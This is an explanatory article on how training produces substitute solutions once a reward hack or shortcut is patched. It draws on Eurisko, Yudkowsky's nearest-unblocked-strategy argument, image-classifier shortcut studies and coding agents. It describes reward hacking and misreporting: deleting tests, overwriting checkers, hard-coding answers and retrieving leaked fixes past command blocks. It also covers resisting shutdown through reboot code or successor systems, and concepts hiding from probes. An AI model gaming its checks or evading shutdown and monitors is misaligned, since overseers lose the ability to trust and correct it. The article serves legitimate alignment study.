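# Substitute solutions: what training finds when the first solution is forbidden

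## What a substitute solution is and why training finds one

In machine learning, a substitute solution is a second way for a model to score well on its training objective that training finds after developers block the first. For example, a coding model might learn to pass its tests by deleting them. If its developers penalise deletion, the model may stop deleting tests and later learn to overwrite the program that runs them. Something similar can happen when developers try to erase a concept from a model, make it forget dangerous knowledge or train it to refuse harmful requests. When the fault they were watching for disappears, they have to find out whether the model has lost it, still has it in a hidden form, or has replaced it with something else that does the same job.

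### Eurisko and the rule changes

The pattern is older than modern machine learning. In 1981 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, entered a national tournament for Trillion Credit Squadron, a science-fiction naval wargame he had never played. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on warships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. A program called Eurisko did most of the designing. It mutated fleets, ran simulated battles between them, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules.

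*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a fleet that the program Eurisko designed for a game. Most rivals brought about 20 ships, each built around one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small missile batteries. It also had one tiny unarmed ship that no normal weapon could hit. If a battle went badly, Lenat could leave that ship alone at the front, withdraw the others for repair and start the fight again. Eurisko also used smaller tricks based on the arithmetic of the rules. A hit on a crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, and the first hit left enough crew to run the ship. The fleet won, and most of its opponents resigned within two rounds of combat.

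The organisers changed the rules. Doug Housman (1982) drafted a list of fixes in *TRILLION CREDIT SQUADRON Tournament Rules Modifications*: a roll of twelve should always hit a fighter, missiles should have weight and run out, and tournament play should drop repairs altogether. This was only a draft, but Lenat confirms that the organisers adopted the ban on repairs and that it made the unhittable ship nearly worthless. In *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, the journalist George Johnson (1984) reports from an interview with Lenat that the final rules came out only a week or so before the 1982 event. Eurisko still won again. The new rules had opened new loopholes. For example, a fleet could benefit if a damaged ship sank itself and no longer slowed the others.

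The second fleet looked nothing like the first. Most of its ships were very fast and had no armour. But its advantage came from the same source, which Lenat himself identified as anomalies and unforeseen interactions among the rules, with little bearing on real naval design. Anyone who checked the 1982 fleet only for heavy armour would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

Eurisko is an imperfect precedent for a neural network, though. Lenat went through its output every morning, threw out bad rules and rewarded good ones, and he credited himself with 60% of the win and Eurisko with 40%. The case is good evidence about searching a long rulebook with a person's help, but it bears on training only by analogy, so the argument can't depend on it.

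### What training adjusts

Eurisko kept its knowledge in readable rules, whereas a modern model keeps it in weights, the numbers inside a neural network. Training adjusts these weights. In training by loss, each example comes with a target, a formula called the loss measures how far the model's output is from that target, and gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In training by reward, or reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a scorer gives it a number, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, without needing a target. Fine-tuning is further training after a model's main training, usually on something narrower.

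Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a rule for choosing actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) denotes a policy by π(a|s), the probability of action a in situation s. A penalty term is an amount developers subtract from the reward when a detector finds something they dislike. A patch is any change to a rule, penalty or environment that blocks one observed form of a behaviour. The learned solution is the way a trained model has learned to score well, whether or not anyone intended it.

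Researchers call it reward hacking when a learned solution scores well without doing what the designers meant the reward to measure. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) traces it to two overlapping sources. Sometimes the reward reinforces the wrong behaviour, and sometimes the reward is reasonable but a bug or omission in the environment lets the agent skip the task. Fixing the first problem requires a different reward, and fixing the second requires repairing the environment. Penalising only the behaviour someone noticed may leave both problems in place.

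### The argument in symbols

Write R(x) for the reward that behaviour x earns, and suppose training has settled on X, the behaviour with the highest reward. Developers dislike X. They build a detector from the cases they have seen and subtract a penalty P(x), which equals some amount c when the detector fires and zero otherwise. Training now maximises

R(x) − P(x).

If c is large enough, X no longer scores highest, and the behaviour that replaces it is usually the one with the highest R among those the detector misses. The formula includes no bonus for the behaviour the developers intended, so that behaviour comes out on top only if the penalty lowers every higher-scoring behaviour below it.

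The new highest-scoring solution is likely to resemble X, because whatever made X score well usually applies to similar solutions too. If deleting tests scores well because the model can write to the test folder, then the candidates include everything else that write access allows, and only some of them will look like deletion.

The penalty is itself a proxy for what developers want, and it can fail as other proxies do. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model, which is trained to predict human preferences, may not be accurate on the outputs that optimisation produces, even if it is accurate on the outputs it was trained on. A detector fitted to last month's hacks has the same weakness, and training will exploit it.

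In this invented example, a coding model has four ways to get a score, and each patch lowers the score from one of them by 5. Bold marks the winner at each stage.

| Behaviour | No patch | Patch 1: deletion | Patch 2: overwriting | Patch 3: hard-coding | Checker repaired instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the tests | **10** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Overwrite the checker | 9.8 | **9.8** | 4.8 | 4.8 | 2 |
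| Hard-code the answers | 9.5 | 9.5 | **9.5** | 4.5 | 2 |
| Honest work | 7 | 7 | 7 | **7** | **7** |

Honest work becomes the highest-scoring behaviour only after three patches. After the first patch, deletions can fall to zero while the top score drops only from 10 to 9.8. That small drop should worry people, because the score would have fallen to 7 if honest work had replaced the deletions.

The last column shows the effect of a single repair. Developers run the checker from a copy the model can't reach, on new inputs drawn at grading time. Deleting and overwriting no longer affect the score, hard-coded answers fit only the old inputs, and all three hacks score 2, the same as unfinished code. The repair works because all three hacks depended on a checker that the model could tamper with or predict.

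Patching works worse than the table suggests when detectors miss some hacks. Suppose the detector catches deletion only half the time. The expected score of deletion is then 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, which is still higher than the score for honest work. Once the other two hacks are blocked, the model goes back to deleting tests, and training favours the deletions the detector misses. With a penalty of 5, the detector has to catch more than 60% of deletions for honest work to score higher.

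Lenat faced the same choice between patch and repair in Eurisko. One of the first rules the program invented rose to a worth of 999 out of 1,000, and at first Lenat could not see why. The rule was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture appeared. Blocking this kind of cheating case by case was hard because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might write. Lenat eventually fixed this with a small layer of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

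Language models give similar results. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes 100 rounds of patching in simulated environments, including one about pharmaceutical patents and one about credit cards. Loopholes kept accumulating through the last round. Many patches addressed the visible wording of an exploit, and later outputs often kept the same mechanism while looking more compliant with the patch. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), coding agents switched to hacks that used the network after hacks through git, the version-control system, were blocked.

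Substitution is not inevitable. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports an experiment that applied a flat penalty for detected hacking to a model with about seven billion weights that had already learned to hack. The true reward, which is given for really solving the problem, recovered and kept improving. The penalty relied on access during training to the true reward or to whether the model had hacked, so presumably few substitutes could have gone undetected. The formula predicts this result when P covers everything that outscores honest work. Developers can't always arrange that, because in many tasks they can't check the true reward at all.

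### Nearest unblocked strategy and patch resistance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI alignment, gave the argument its best-known form in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of the subject. Programmers build an AI to make people happy, and it starts planning to give them heroin. They subtract 100 points for administering heroin, so the AI moves to cocaine. As the programmers widen the category to cover each new plan, the AI finds another just outside it, first a new drug that is on nobody's list, then a machine that administers heroin on its behalf, then paying people to do it, and then an advertising campaign.

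In Yudkowsky's version, the patch appears to work at first, a step the table leaves out. The programmers add a penalty P_i to the objective U_i to get U_(i+1), whose best available option looks fine, and the AI goes back to telling jokes and carrying out the rubbish. The trouble returns only when the AI becomes more capable and can conceive of more options. The new best option is then a close variant of the old bad one, with the smallest change that evades P_i. Testing a patch on today's model therefore gives little evidence about whether it will work on a stronger one.

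Yudkowsky expects substitute solutions only under three conditions. The system must be running some kind of search, so that when one option is closed it can find another that meets the same criterion. The domain must also be too rich for anyone to list all the neighbours of the bad option. In noughts and crosses, a programmer can forbid the centre square and check every other square to confirm that none is strategically equivalent, but nobody can do the same for drugs. Finally, the programmers must lack an exact test for what they want. Chess is rich, but a chess program has an exact definition of a win, so nobody has to keep patching what counts as good play. The resulting advice is to let a system act only within a set of approved options, rather than allow everything that isn't on a blacklist.

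Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, accepted the logic in a comment on the entry but doubted that it mattered much. He argued that a system that maximises some goal minus an ad hoc penalty looks doomed from the start, so sensible people would not build one. Yudkowsky thought they disagreed about whether advanced systems will end up maximising anything over a rich space. Christiano seems to have been too optimistic about what people would build. The Countdown-Code penalty is such a design, though it was used on a model far less capable than the agents he and Yudkowsky were discussing.

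A companion entry, Arbital's *Patch resistance*, generalises the idea. A problem is patch-resistant if most simple fixes would make it reappear in another form, though it may still be solvable. Yudkowsky gives two causes. First, some intermediate steps, such as staying switched on, serve almost any goal. If programmers penalise an AI for deleting its shutdown code, it writes a function that reboots it after the shutdown. If they penalise that too, it builds a second system to carry on its work. Second, what people value is complicated, so maximising a simple stand-in, such as smiling or pleasure, produces an outcome they don't want, and each correction leads to a different unwanted outcome.

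Present-day reward hacking can occur without either cause at full strength. A writable test folder is enough. The entry offers a historical comparison that fits these simpler cases. Early AI researchers tried to write logical rules for situations like a burglar alarm that an earthquake can also set off, and they needed a new exception for every combination. Causal models removed that need because they captured the structure behind the exceptions. When a model keeps needing new patches, it is reasonable to guess that those patches also share an underlying structure that nobody has captured yet.

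### Armstrong's reply

Stuart Armstrong, also an alignment researcher, proposed in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* that the system could do the generalising itself. In his example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner forbids breaking white vases. The robot then breaks a blue one, the owner forbids that too, and so on through the colours. Armstrong suggests giving the robot the whole list of these prohibitions, or patches, and having it learn what they are for, which is presumably to stop it breaking vases. Even the first patch requires some generalising, since it has to cover white vases in every room and every light. A more ambitious version would start with patches as different as "don't vacuum the cat" and "don't use bleach on paintings", in the hope that the system would infer a ban on imprisoning children.

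Armstrong left open whether any practical number of examples would be enough, and whether the system might learn to manipulate the human instead. One commenter on the post argued that gradient descent tends to find simple hypotheses before complicated ones, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that this helps only when the intended rule is the simple one. If people give reward by pressing a button, the simplest hypothesis that fits may well be the wrong one, "reward comes from button presses". In a later comment, someone who is evidently Armstrong disowns the post as old, without giving reasons.

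Yudkowsky and Armstrong disagree about what a patch is. In Yudkowsky's story, a patch is a term in a sum, and the system maximises that sum as written even if it understands what the programmers meant. Armstrong treats a patch as evidence about what people want, and his system acts on what it infers from that evidence.

Ordinary training falls somewhere between the two. A penalty on deleting tests changes weights that other behaviours share. If the network handles deletion and overwriting through one internal feature, something like "interfere with the tests", the penalty suppresses both, as Armstrong would hope. But overwriting still earns a reward of 9.8 every time it happens, so training makes it more likely again. The useful generalisation probably lasts only while the substitute rarely occurs during training.

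### Why the best substitute may never appear

The formula picks out the global optimum, the highest-scoring behaviour of all, but gradient training doesn't compare every behaviour. It takes small steps from the current policy, and in reinforcement learning it learns only from actions the policy has tried. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that an agent that always chooses the same action may never discover a better one.

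Return to the coding model just after the first patch. Suppose it still deletes tests in about 90% of attempts, hard-codes answers in 5%, works honestly in 5%, and overwrites the checker once in a thousand. Average reward is about 5.3. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the push on a behaviour is proportional to its current probability times the margin by which its reward beats the average:

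- hard-coding: 0.05 × 4.2 = 0.21
- honest work: 0.05 × 1.7 = 0.085
- overwriting: 0.001 × 4.5 = 0.0045

Overwriting earns the highest score, but training reinforces hard-coding nearly fifty times as much, so hard-coding may well take over first. If overwriting were even rarer, at one attempt in ten million, there would be only about a 1% chance of the model trying it at all in a run of 100,000 attempts. A substitute is therefore likely only if it is rewarded and close enough to what the model already does for the model to try it.

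How far training gets toward a substitute solution depends on the training setup as well as the model. *SimHack* (2026) shows that runs from the same starting policy can begin hacking at very different times when researchers change the training prompts, the number of attempts or the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Developers who stop monitoring early may conclude that a patch worked when it would have failed in a longer run.

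The intended solution also has to be one the model can learn. In one sorting task in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), the model tried its hack even on prompts where the hack was unavailable, and this completely prevented it from learning the intended behaviour. Blocking a hack in such a model does not by itself teach it the skill it lacks.

### Removed, hidden, relocated

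When an unwanted behaviour stops showing up, one of three things has happened.

The solution may be **removed**, meaning the model no longer has it and regains it no faster than a comparable model that never had it. Similarly, if relearning your childhood phone number takes as long as learning a stranger's, you have forgotten it. The comparison matters because almost any model can learn almost any behaviour with enough training, so showing that a fault can return proves little. Reactivation tests therefore measure how fast it returns.

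The first solution may be **hidden**, meaning it is still in the weights but no longer shows in the outputs that anyone checks. Similarly, a person who has not cycled for ten years looks the same as a person who never learned, until both try to ride.

The behaviour may instead be **relocated**, meaning that the model reaches the same end by another route or keeps the behaviour in situations that training did not cover. Similarly, a smoker whose family bans cigarettes indoors may switch to nicotine gum or smoke in the garden. In either case, someone who checked only the living room would find nothing wrong.

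A model can show more than one of these at once. After the first patch in the coding example, the model has switched from deleting tests to another hack. The habit of deleting tests may also remain in the weights and return when the penalty is removed.

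## Predicting which substitute will appear

A penalty pushes training towards the highest-reward behaviour that the model can find and the penalty doesn't cover. To predict that behaviour, developers need to know what earned the reward originally, what else would earn it, and which of those alternatives the model can easily learn. The best controlled evidence comes from image classifiers, because researchers can build competing cues into the pictures and count how often each one gives the right answer.

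### Predictive cues and easy cues

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a toy example in which a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, position and shape each give the right answer every time, so nothing in the data favours shape, the intended cue. The network learns position. It does well on new pictures of the same kind but gets the shapes wrong when they appear in other places. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on a cue that works on its training data but fails elsewhere.

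Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They built artificial datasets in which the intended cue was right 90% of the time and a rival was right 85% of the time. Networks still relied too heavily on the rival when its signal was 64 times stronger. Linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, were nearly free of this bias, but a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce it. In images, a standard network also favoured the larger of two coloured shapes even when the smaller one predicted the label better, which may explain why networks so often rely on the background instead of the object in front of it.

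Networks also tend to learn simple solutions before complicated ones, which is known as simplicity bias. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues that showed how strong this bias can be. Each picture joined a handwritten digit to a photo of a vehicle. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to predict the label perfectly. The trained networks used only the digit. Swapping the vehicle didn't change their answers, and larger networks behaved the same way.

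The 2026 work examined the strongest components of networks trained on this task and found that the networks generally learn the vehicle half too. If developers removed the digits, training would probably start with part of a replacement already learned. Similarly, *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks learn complex, fine-grained cues once the simple ones no longer compete with them.

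Researchers disagree about what "simple" means. Paren (*Sometimes less is more*, 2026) collects definitions based on the number of straight pieces in a decision boundary, the number of parameters needed, and how easily a linear formula can read the cue before training starts, and expects them mostly to agree in practice. The type of network matters too. In Paren's experiments, transformers, the design behind current language models, coped better with noisy cues than plain layered networks did, but had more trouble learning complex ones. The comparison is rough, since the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters. Still, it's a reason to rank likely substitutes on the kind of model that developers will train.

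Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn the idea into a forecast. They treat a network as if it picked the solution p that gives the shortest total description of its training data:

L(p) + N × D(p)

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the solution p, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the number of extra bits per example that the solution's errors add. A solution that a network learns from few examples has a small L. Suppose a colour cue has L = 200 and D = 0.30, and a shape cue has L = 5,000 and D = 0.06. Colour has the smaller total, L + ND, until N reaches 4,800 / 0.24 = 20,000 examples, and beyond that shape does.

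Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks. The dataset sizes at which networks switched cues correlated with the predicted sizes at 0.976. In one set-up, networks that had relied on the digit's shape, as intended, switched to memorising watermark patterns as the dataset grew. A forecast from a small training run can therefore be wrong about which substitute will appear in a large one.

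### The Whac-A-Mole study

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) gave an early controlled demonstration of substitution. Earlier benchmarks usually contained one misleading cue. Li and colleagues wanted to know what happens to the other cues when a remedy suppresses one of several.

Each picture in the UrbanCars dataset shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object added to its right. The classifier must label the car as urban, such as a sedan, or country, such as a truck. In training, the background and the object each match the car's type 95% of the time. The object might be a fire hydrant for urban cars and a cow for country ones. The two cues vary independently, so both mislead in only 0.25% of training pictures. In the test set, every combination is equally common.

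Li and colleagues tried four kinds of remedy: general changes to the training images, changes aimed at a particular cue, methods that use labels for the cues in each picture, and methods that guess those labels. The table shows some of their results. Each gap is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when the cue points to the wrong answer. A negative gap means that accuracy rose slightly.

| Method | Accuracy on training-like pictures | Background gap | Object gap | Gap when both mislead |
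|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| CutMix (pastes patches between images) | 96.6 | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| SUBG with background labels | 92.6 | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| SUBG with object labels | 93.1 | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| SUBG with both sets of labels | 71.1 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| EIIL, labels guessed after 1 epoch | 95.5 | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
| EIIL, labels guessed after 2 epochs | 95.5 | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |
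| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

SUBG discards training pictures until every labelled combination is equally common. With background labels, it eliminated the background gap, but the object gap grew to 3.24 times its size under ordinary training. With object labels, the background gap grew to 3.9 times its size under ordinary training. With labels for both cues, SUBG fixed both gaps, but it left so few pictures that ordinary accuracy fell to 71.1%.

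EIIL has no labels, so it infers them from the mistakes of a briefly trained model. It then suppresses whichever cue dominated when that model stopped training, and reliance on the other cue grows. The result therefore depends on when training stops. After one epoch, or pass through the data, a normally trained classifier's answers match the background 82.6% of the time and the object about 61% of the time. After the second, they match the background about 71% of the time and the object over 70%.

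The second benchmark, ImageNet-W, uses a cue that occurs naturally in ImageNet, a large collection of photos in 1,000 classes. Li and colleagues noticed that many of the training photos of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they put a similar watermark on all the validation photos, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, partly because it mistook other objects for cartons. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points across the models they tested. Together with existing tests for texture and background, the watermark test let them track three natural cues.

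Substitution was much weaker on ImageNet. For example, training against the texture cue cut one texture gap from 69.4 to 64.0 points, while the watermark's boost to accuracy on cartons rose from 30 to 36 points. That rise amounts to only three of ImageNet's 50 validation photos of cartons, so UrbanCars provides much stronger evidence.

Last Layer Ensemble, Li and colleagues' own remedy, requires someone to name the cues in advance. It alters each cue in turn, for example by swapping backgrounds, and trains a separate final layer on each kind of altered picture. These layers share the rest of the network. Another small classifier estimates which kind of alteration a new picture resembles and weights the final layers accordingly. Separate layers help because the alterations can interfere with each other. For example, repainting a photo to disrupt its texture can make the watermark more conspicuous.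 On UrbanCars the method reduced all three gaps with little loss of ordinary accuracy, and on ImageNet it improved on ordinary training for every cue.

### What later work changed

The effect has held up, but there is now a better explanation for much of it. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) models a classifier as a weighted vote among cues. Suppose the car itself has a weight of 1, the background 2 and the object 1.5. When only the object is misleading, the vote is 1 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.5, and the answer is right. If the background is then neutralised, the vote falls to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the answer is wrong.

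The remedy leaves the weight on the object unchanged but removes the background's contribution, which had been outweighing it. In Alavi's model, neutralising a cue turns a right answer into a wrong one exactly when the winning margin was no larger than that cue's weight. So an apparent substitute may have been in the model all along, and developers could have found it before they intervened.

By the same arithmetic, a partial remedy still helps. When both cues mislead, the vote starts at 1 − 2 − 1.5 = −2.5, and neutralising the background raises it to −0.5. Neutralising the object as well makes it positive. This fits Li and colleagues' figures, in which every method that used labels for just one cue shrank the gap for pictures where both mislead, even while it widened one of the single-cue gaps.

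Alavi also tested the prediction on photographs of birds with two misleading cues, background and watermark. Neutralising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark misled. Neutralising the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background misled. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% or 85.8% with one cue neutralised, and to 98.2% with both. On UrbanCars, an existing remedy called JTT again closed the background gap but widened the object gap, while training on edits that covered both cues closed every gap. Those edits came from a ready-made library, and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 72.0% instead of 94.1% when AI tools generated them.

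Neutralising some cues didn't protect against the others. In a task with eight planted cues, neutralising four of them cut accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading. The model predicts no change for pictures whose misleading cues have all been neutralised, but in a related experiment with four cues, accuracy on such pictures fell by 8.5 points.

Real networks may also shift weight between cues, which Alavi's model leaves out. *MiMu* (2025) reports that classifiers relied less on a background cue when a watermark cue was also present in training. If cues compete like this, removing one could strengthen another as well as expose it.

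### Penalising a network for repeating itself

In the image experiments, researchers suppressed a cue in the data. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, instead penalised the old way of computing the answer. A recurrent network feeds its own activity back into itself at each time step, which lets it remember earlier inputs. Neuroscientists train small recurrent networks on laboratory tasks, and on some tasks nearly all the networks arrive at the same solution.

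Qian and Pehlevan trained a reference network normally, then trained a second one on the same task to minimise

task error + λS.

S is the share of the reference network's activity that a linear formula can reconstruct from the second network's activity, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). λ sets the strength of the penalty. They left out the part of the activity that drives the output, because any two networks that solve the task must share it. They then penalised a third network for resembling either of the first two.

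The experiments used three tasks. In the first, the network receives two noisy streams of numbers and a signal indicating which one to add up. In the second, it remembers whether the last pulse in each of three channels was positive or negative. In the third, it receives an angle and outputs it after a delay. Normally trained networks solve all three using steady states, patterns of activity that persist once the network reaches them. In the angle task, these states form a ring with one position for each angle. The penalised networks mostly used oscillations, and in the angle task the activity holding the angle kept rotating during the delay.

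Normally trained networks could reconstruct each other's activity almost perfectly, but penalised networks were much worse at reconstructing the activity of normally trained ones. In the angle task, the penalised networks' reconstruction score was still well above zero, but it fell to zero when Qian and Pehlevan removed the part of the activity that drives the output. The same happened in the pulse task. In the adding task, the second alternative solution kept some resemblance to the standard one that the first had lost.

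A low score is weak evidence on its own, because training pushed it down directly. Qian and Pehlevan therefore tested the networks in conditions that were rare or absent in training. For the angle task, they varied the noise and the memory load, which is the delay's share of the time from when the angle appears until the network must answer. The first alternative clearly beat the standard networks when noise and memory load were both high, and clearly lost when memory load was low. In the other two tasks, the second alternative did moderately better under heavy noise. A disguised copy of the standard solution should have had the same strengths and weaknesses.

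Standard networks usually did better than those with alternative solutions in the conditions used for training. The networks also had only 128 units, and the tasks were chosen because training normally converges on one solution. Training doesn't always converge this way. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that networks with similar scores on the same task can differ strikingly inside.

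### Re-encoding the old solution or computing a new one

If S had measured how much of the new network's activity the reference network could reconstruct, the penalty would not have ruled out the old solution. The new network could have kept that solution in a few dimensions and filled the rest with irrelevant noise. Qian and Pehlevan show that the score would then fall to about k/P, where k is the number of dimensions the old solution uses and P is the number of recorded moments. With k = 3 and a batch of 32 trials of 100 steps each, the score would be 3/3,200, or about 0.1%, even though the old solution was intact. Their S, which measures how much of the reference network's activity the new network can reconstruct, would still be 1.

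In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe similar escapes in larger models. They monitor a concept with a probe, a small predictor that reads it from a model's internal activity. When they trained models against a probe's reading, the concept sometimes moved to a different direction in that activity, or into a nonlinear code that a linear probe can't read. In most of their settings, a newly fitted linear probe could find the concept again, so a low reading from the old probe may only mean that the concept has moved.

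Which fix will work depends on whether the model has re-encoded the old solution or found a different one. If a coding model can no longer delete its tests with one command and starts using another, it has re-encoded the old solution, and making the test folder read-only blocks both commands. If it starts hard-coding the expected answers, it has found a different solution, which a read-only folder won't stop but new inputs at grading time will. Developers can often tell the two apart by changing the conditions and checking whether the new behaviour fails where the old one did.

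### Listing the likely substitutes

Suppose a chatbot's reward model overrates long answers, and its developers plan to stop it from rewarding length. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) notes that such models can reward keywords, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or length regardless of quality, so the developers already know of two possible substitutes, keywords and sycophancy. They could proceed as follows.

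1. **Find what paid for the behaviour.** The reward model learned from pairs of answers in which people marked the better one. The developers count how often the longer answer won.
2. **List what else pays.** They make the same count for agreement with the user, impressive keywords, confident tone and anything else that a reader might notice, including combinations.
3. **Measure how strongly the model uses each cue.** They edit one cue at a time, keep the quality fixed and record how far the score moves. It isn't enough to check whether the preferred answer changes, because other cues can outvote the edited one. In Alavi's eight-cue task, a test of that kind found nothing in three runs out of five. The developers also make comparable edits that shouldn't matter, as a baseline, and check by hand that the real edits left the quality alone.
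4. **Work out what happens when the cue goes.** Suppose the weights come out at 1 for quality, 1.5 for length, 0.8 for agreement and 0.4 for keywords. If the better answer is longer but the worse one has the flattery and the keywords, the vote is 1 + 1.5 − 0.8 − 0.4 = 1.3, and the better answer wins. Without length it is −0.2, and the worse one wins. Agreement is the likeliest substitute, especially if the chatbot already flatters users now and then, since reinforcement learning can only build on what the chatbot tries. The developers should set aside pairs like this before they change anything.
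5. **Repeat after each change.** *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) warns that a measure of availability can miss a shortcut that a network learns later than another. The developers therefore retrain, measure again and continue until quality outweighs all the remaining cues together. With these numbers, neutralising either agreement or keywords as well as length would be enough. Agreement is the safer choice, because quality's weight of 1 then has only 0.4 against it instead of 0.8.

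## Closing loopholes in a training environment

Developers who have listed the likely substitutes can try to remove them from the training environment, so that training never rewards the model for using them. The best-documented attempts involve coding agents, which are language models that read and edit files and run commands over many steps. These agents can search the computer that holds their task, which sometimes also holds the answer.

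### How a repository leaks the answer

Most training tasks for coding agents start as real bugs. Developers take an open-source project, pick a bug that someone has already fixed, and restore the project's files to the version just before the fix. The agent gets the old files and a description of the bug. When it stops, a script runs tests the agent hasn't seen, which fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. If they pass on the agent's code, the agent earns its reward.

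Nobody has to read the agent's work, so developers can train agents on a huge number of tasks. But Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* why winding back a project's files isn't enough to hide the published fix. Git stores each saved version of a project, and branches and tags are only named pointers to these versions. Deleting a pointer doesn't delete the version, which stays in storage until a clean-up removes it. A project that looks three years old may therefore still contain the fix, and an agent that knows the right commands can find it.

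Training can reinforce this quickly. *MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an early run in which agents had to add features to existing software. The agents used leaked reference code in 12.33% of all attempts but in 42.84% of rewarded attempts, which are the ones training reinforces. Zhang and colleagues then protected the test files and removed the leaks they had identified.

Agents also use leaks on tasks they could probably solve honestly. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (2026), Jain, who works on the coding tool Cursor, examined solutions to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of such repair tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, at its "Max" setting, retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes. If that share held across the benchmark, retrieval accounted for about 55 of the model's 87.1 points. When Jain's team sealed the Git history and restricted internet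 access, the score fell by only 14.1 points, to 73.0. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7 to 54.0.

### Blocking the way to the published fix

Alibaba's Qwen team encountered the problem while training a coding model, as described in the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026). The team took the already standard precaution of removing branches, tags and remotes (a project's saved links to its online copies). This was meant to stop agents from finding future versions with a command that lists all history, as earlier agents had done.

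Later in reinforcement learning, as the model became more capable, its agents found other ways to get the published fix. The team had removed the links but left the internet connection, so some agents reconnected the project to GitHub, the website that hosted it. Others downloaded a fresh copy with Git or a general download tool such as curl.

Cutting that connection would have closed all these routes. The team thought this was unreasonable, because agents legitimately need the network to install packages and read documentation. Instead, the team blocked any command that contained both a link to a code repository and a keyword such as "git", "curl" or "wget". An agent that tried such a command was told that the action was prohibited.

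This rule is broader than the first protection, but it still matches the text of a command. A newer release of the same package includes the fix, and the command to install it contains no repository link, so the rule wouldn't block that command.

After adding the rule, the team read records of the agents' work and concluded that reward hacking had been "effectively eliminated". Reading records is a good way to check for this particular hack, because an agent has to run a command to download a fix, and a reader can see that command. The finding is decent evidence that the methods the team knew about no longer earned reward.

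It's weaker evidence about other routes. The team doesn't say how many records it read or how it chose them, and a clean sample can miss rare cases, a limit quantified in a later section. People also tend to notice the hacks they are looking for, and installing a package or writing a wrong repair that happens to pass the tests looks like ordinary work.

Inspection also can't show what the model would do if the block disappeared. In an experiment that bears on this question, Gui gave nine models 20 hard tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel, with the network cut off and all later history deleted. Eight of the nine models searched for an existing answer, though there was none to find. In one run, a DeepSeek model was asked to fix a timing bug in Linux. The model guessed that it was in a benchmark, looked for leftover versions in Git's storage, tried the internet, searched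 the disk for a second copy of the source, and finally settled for writing its own plan.

Gui's counts are probably too high, because they include commands that an honest engineer might run, such as listing the installed libraries. The models' written reasoning is harder to explain innocently, since some of it includes the explicit aim of getting the answer. Gui argues that models learned this behavior in leaky training environments. That is plausible, but Gui studied the models only after training.

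Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception, and Gui concludes that recent Claude models have overcome an earlier tendency to hack. That is hard to accept because Jain found that the same model retrieved most of its successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro. But the conditions were quite different. Gui's agents could only read files and write plans, and had nothing to retrieve, while Jain tested the model at its "Max" setting. A model's clean record in one environment may be weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

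### Searching for exploits before training

The Qwen team added its blocking rule after agents had found new routes. Developers at the electronics company Xiaomi tried to find the routes first. *MiMo-V2.6* (October 2026) describes early experiments in which agents hacked repair tasks in several ways. One agent, asked to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest, installed a newer release and read the repaired source. Others downloaded the repaired file, copied a newer version of the whole project or read the online discussion of the fix.

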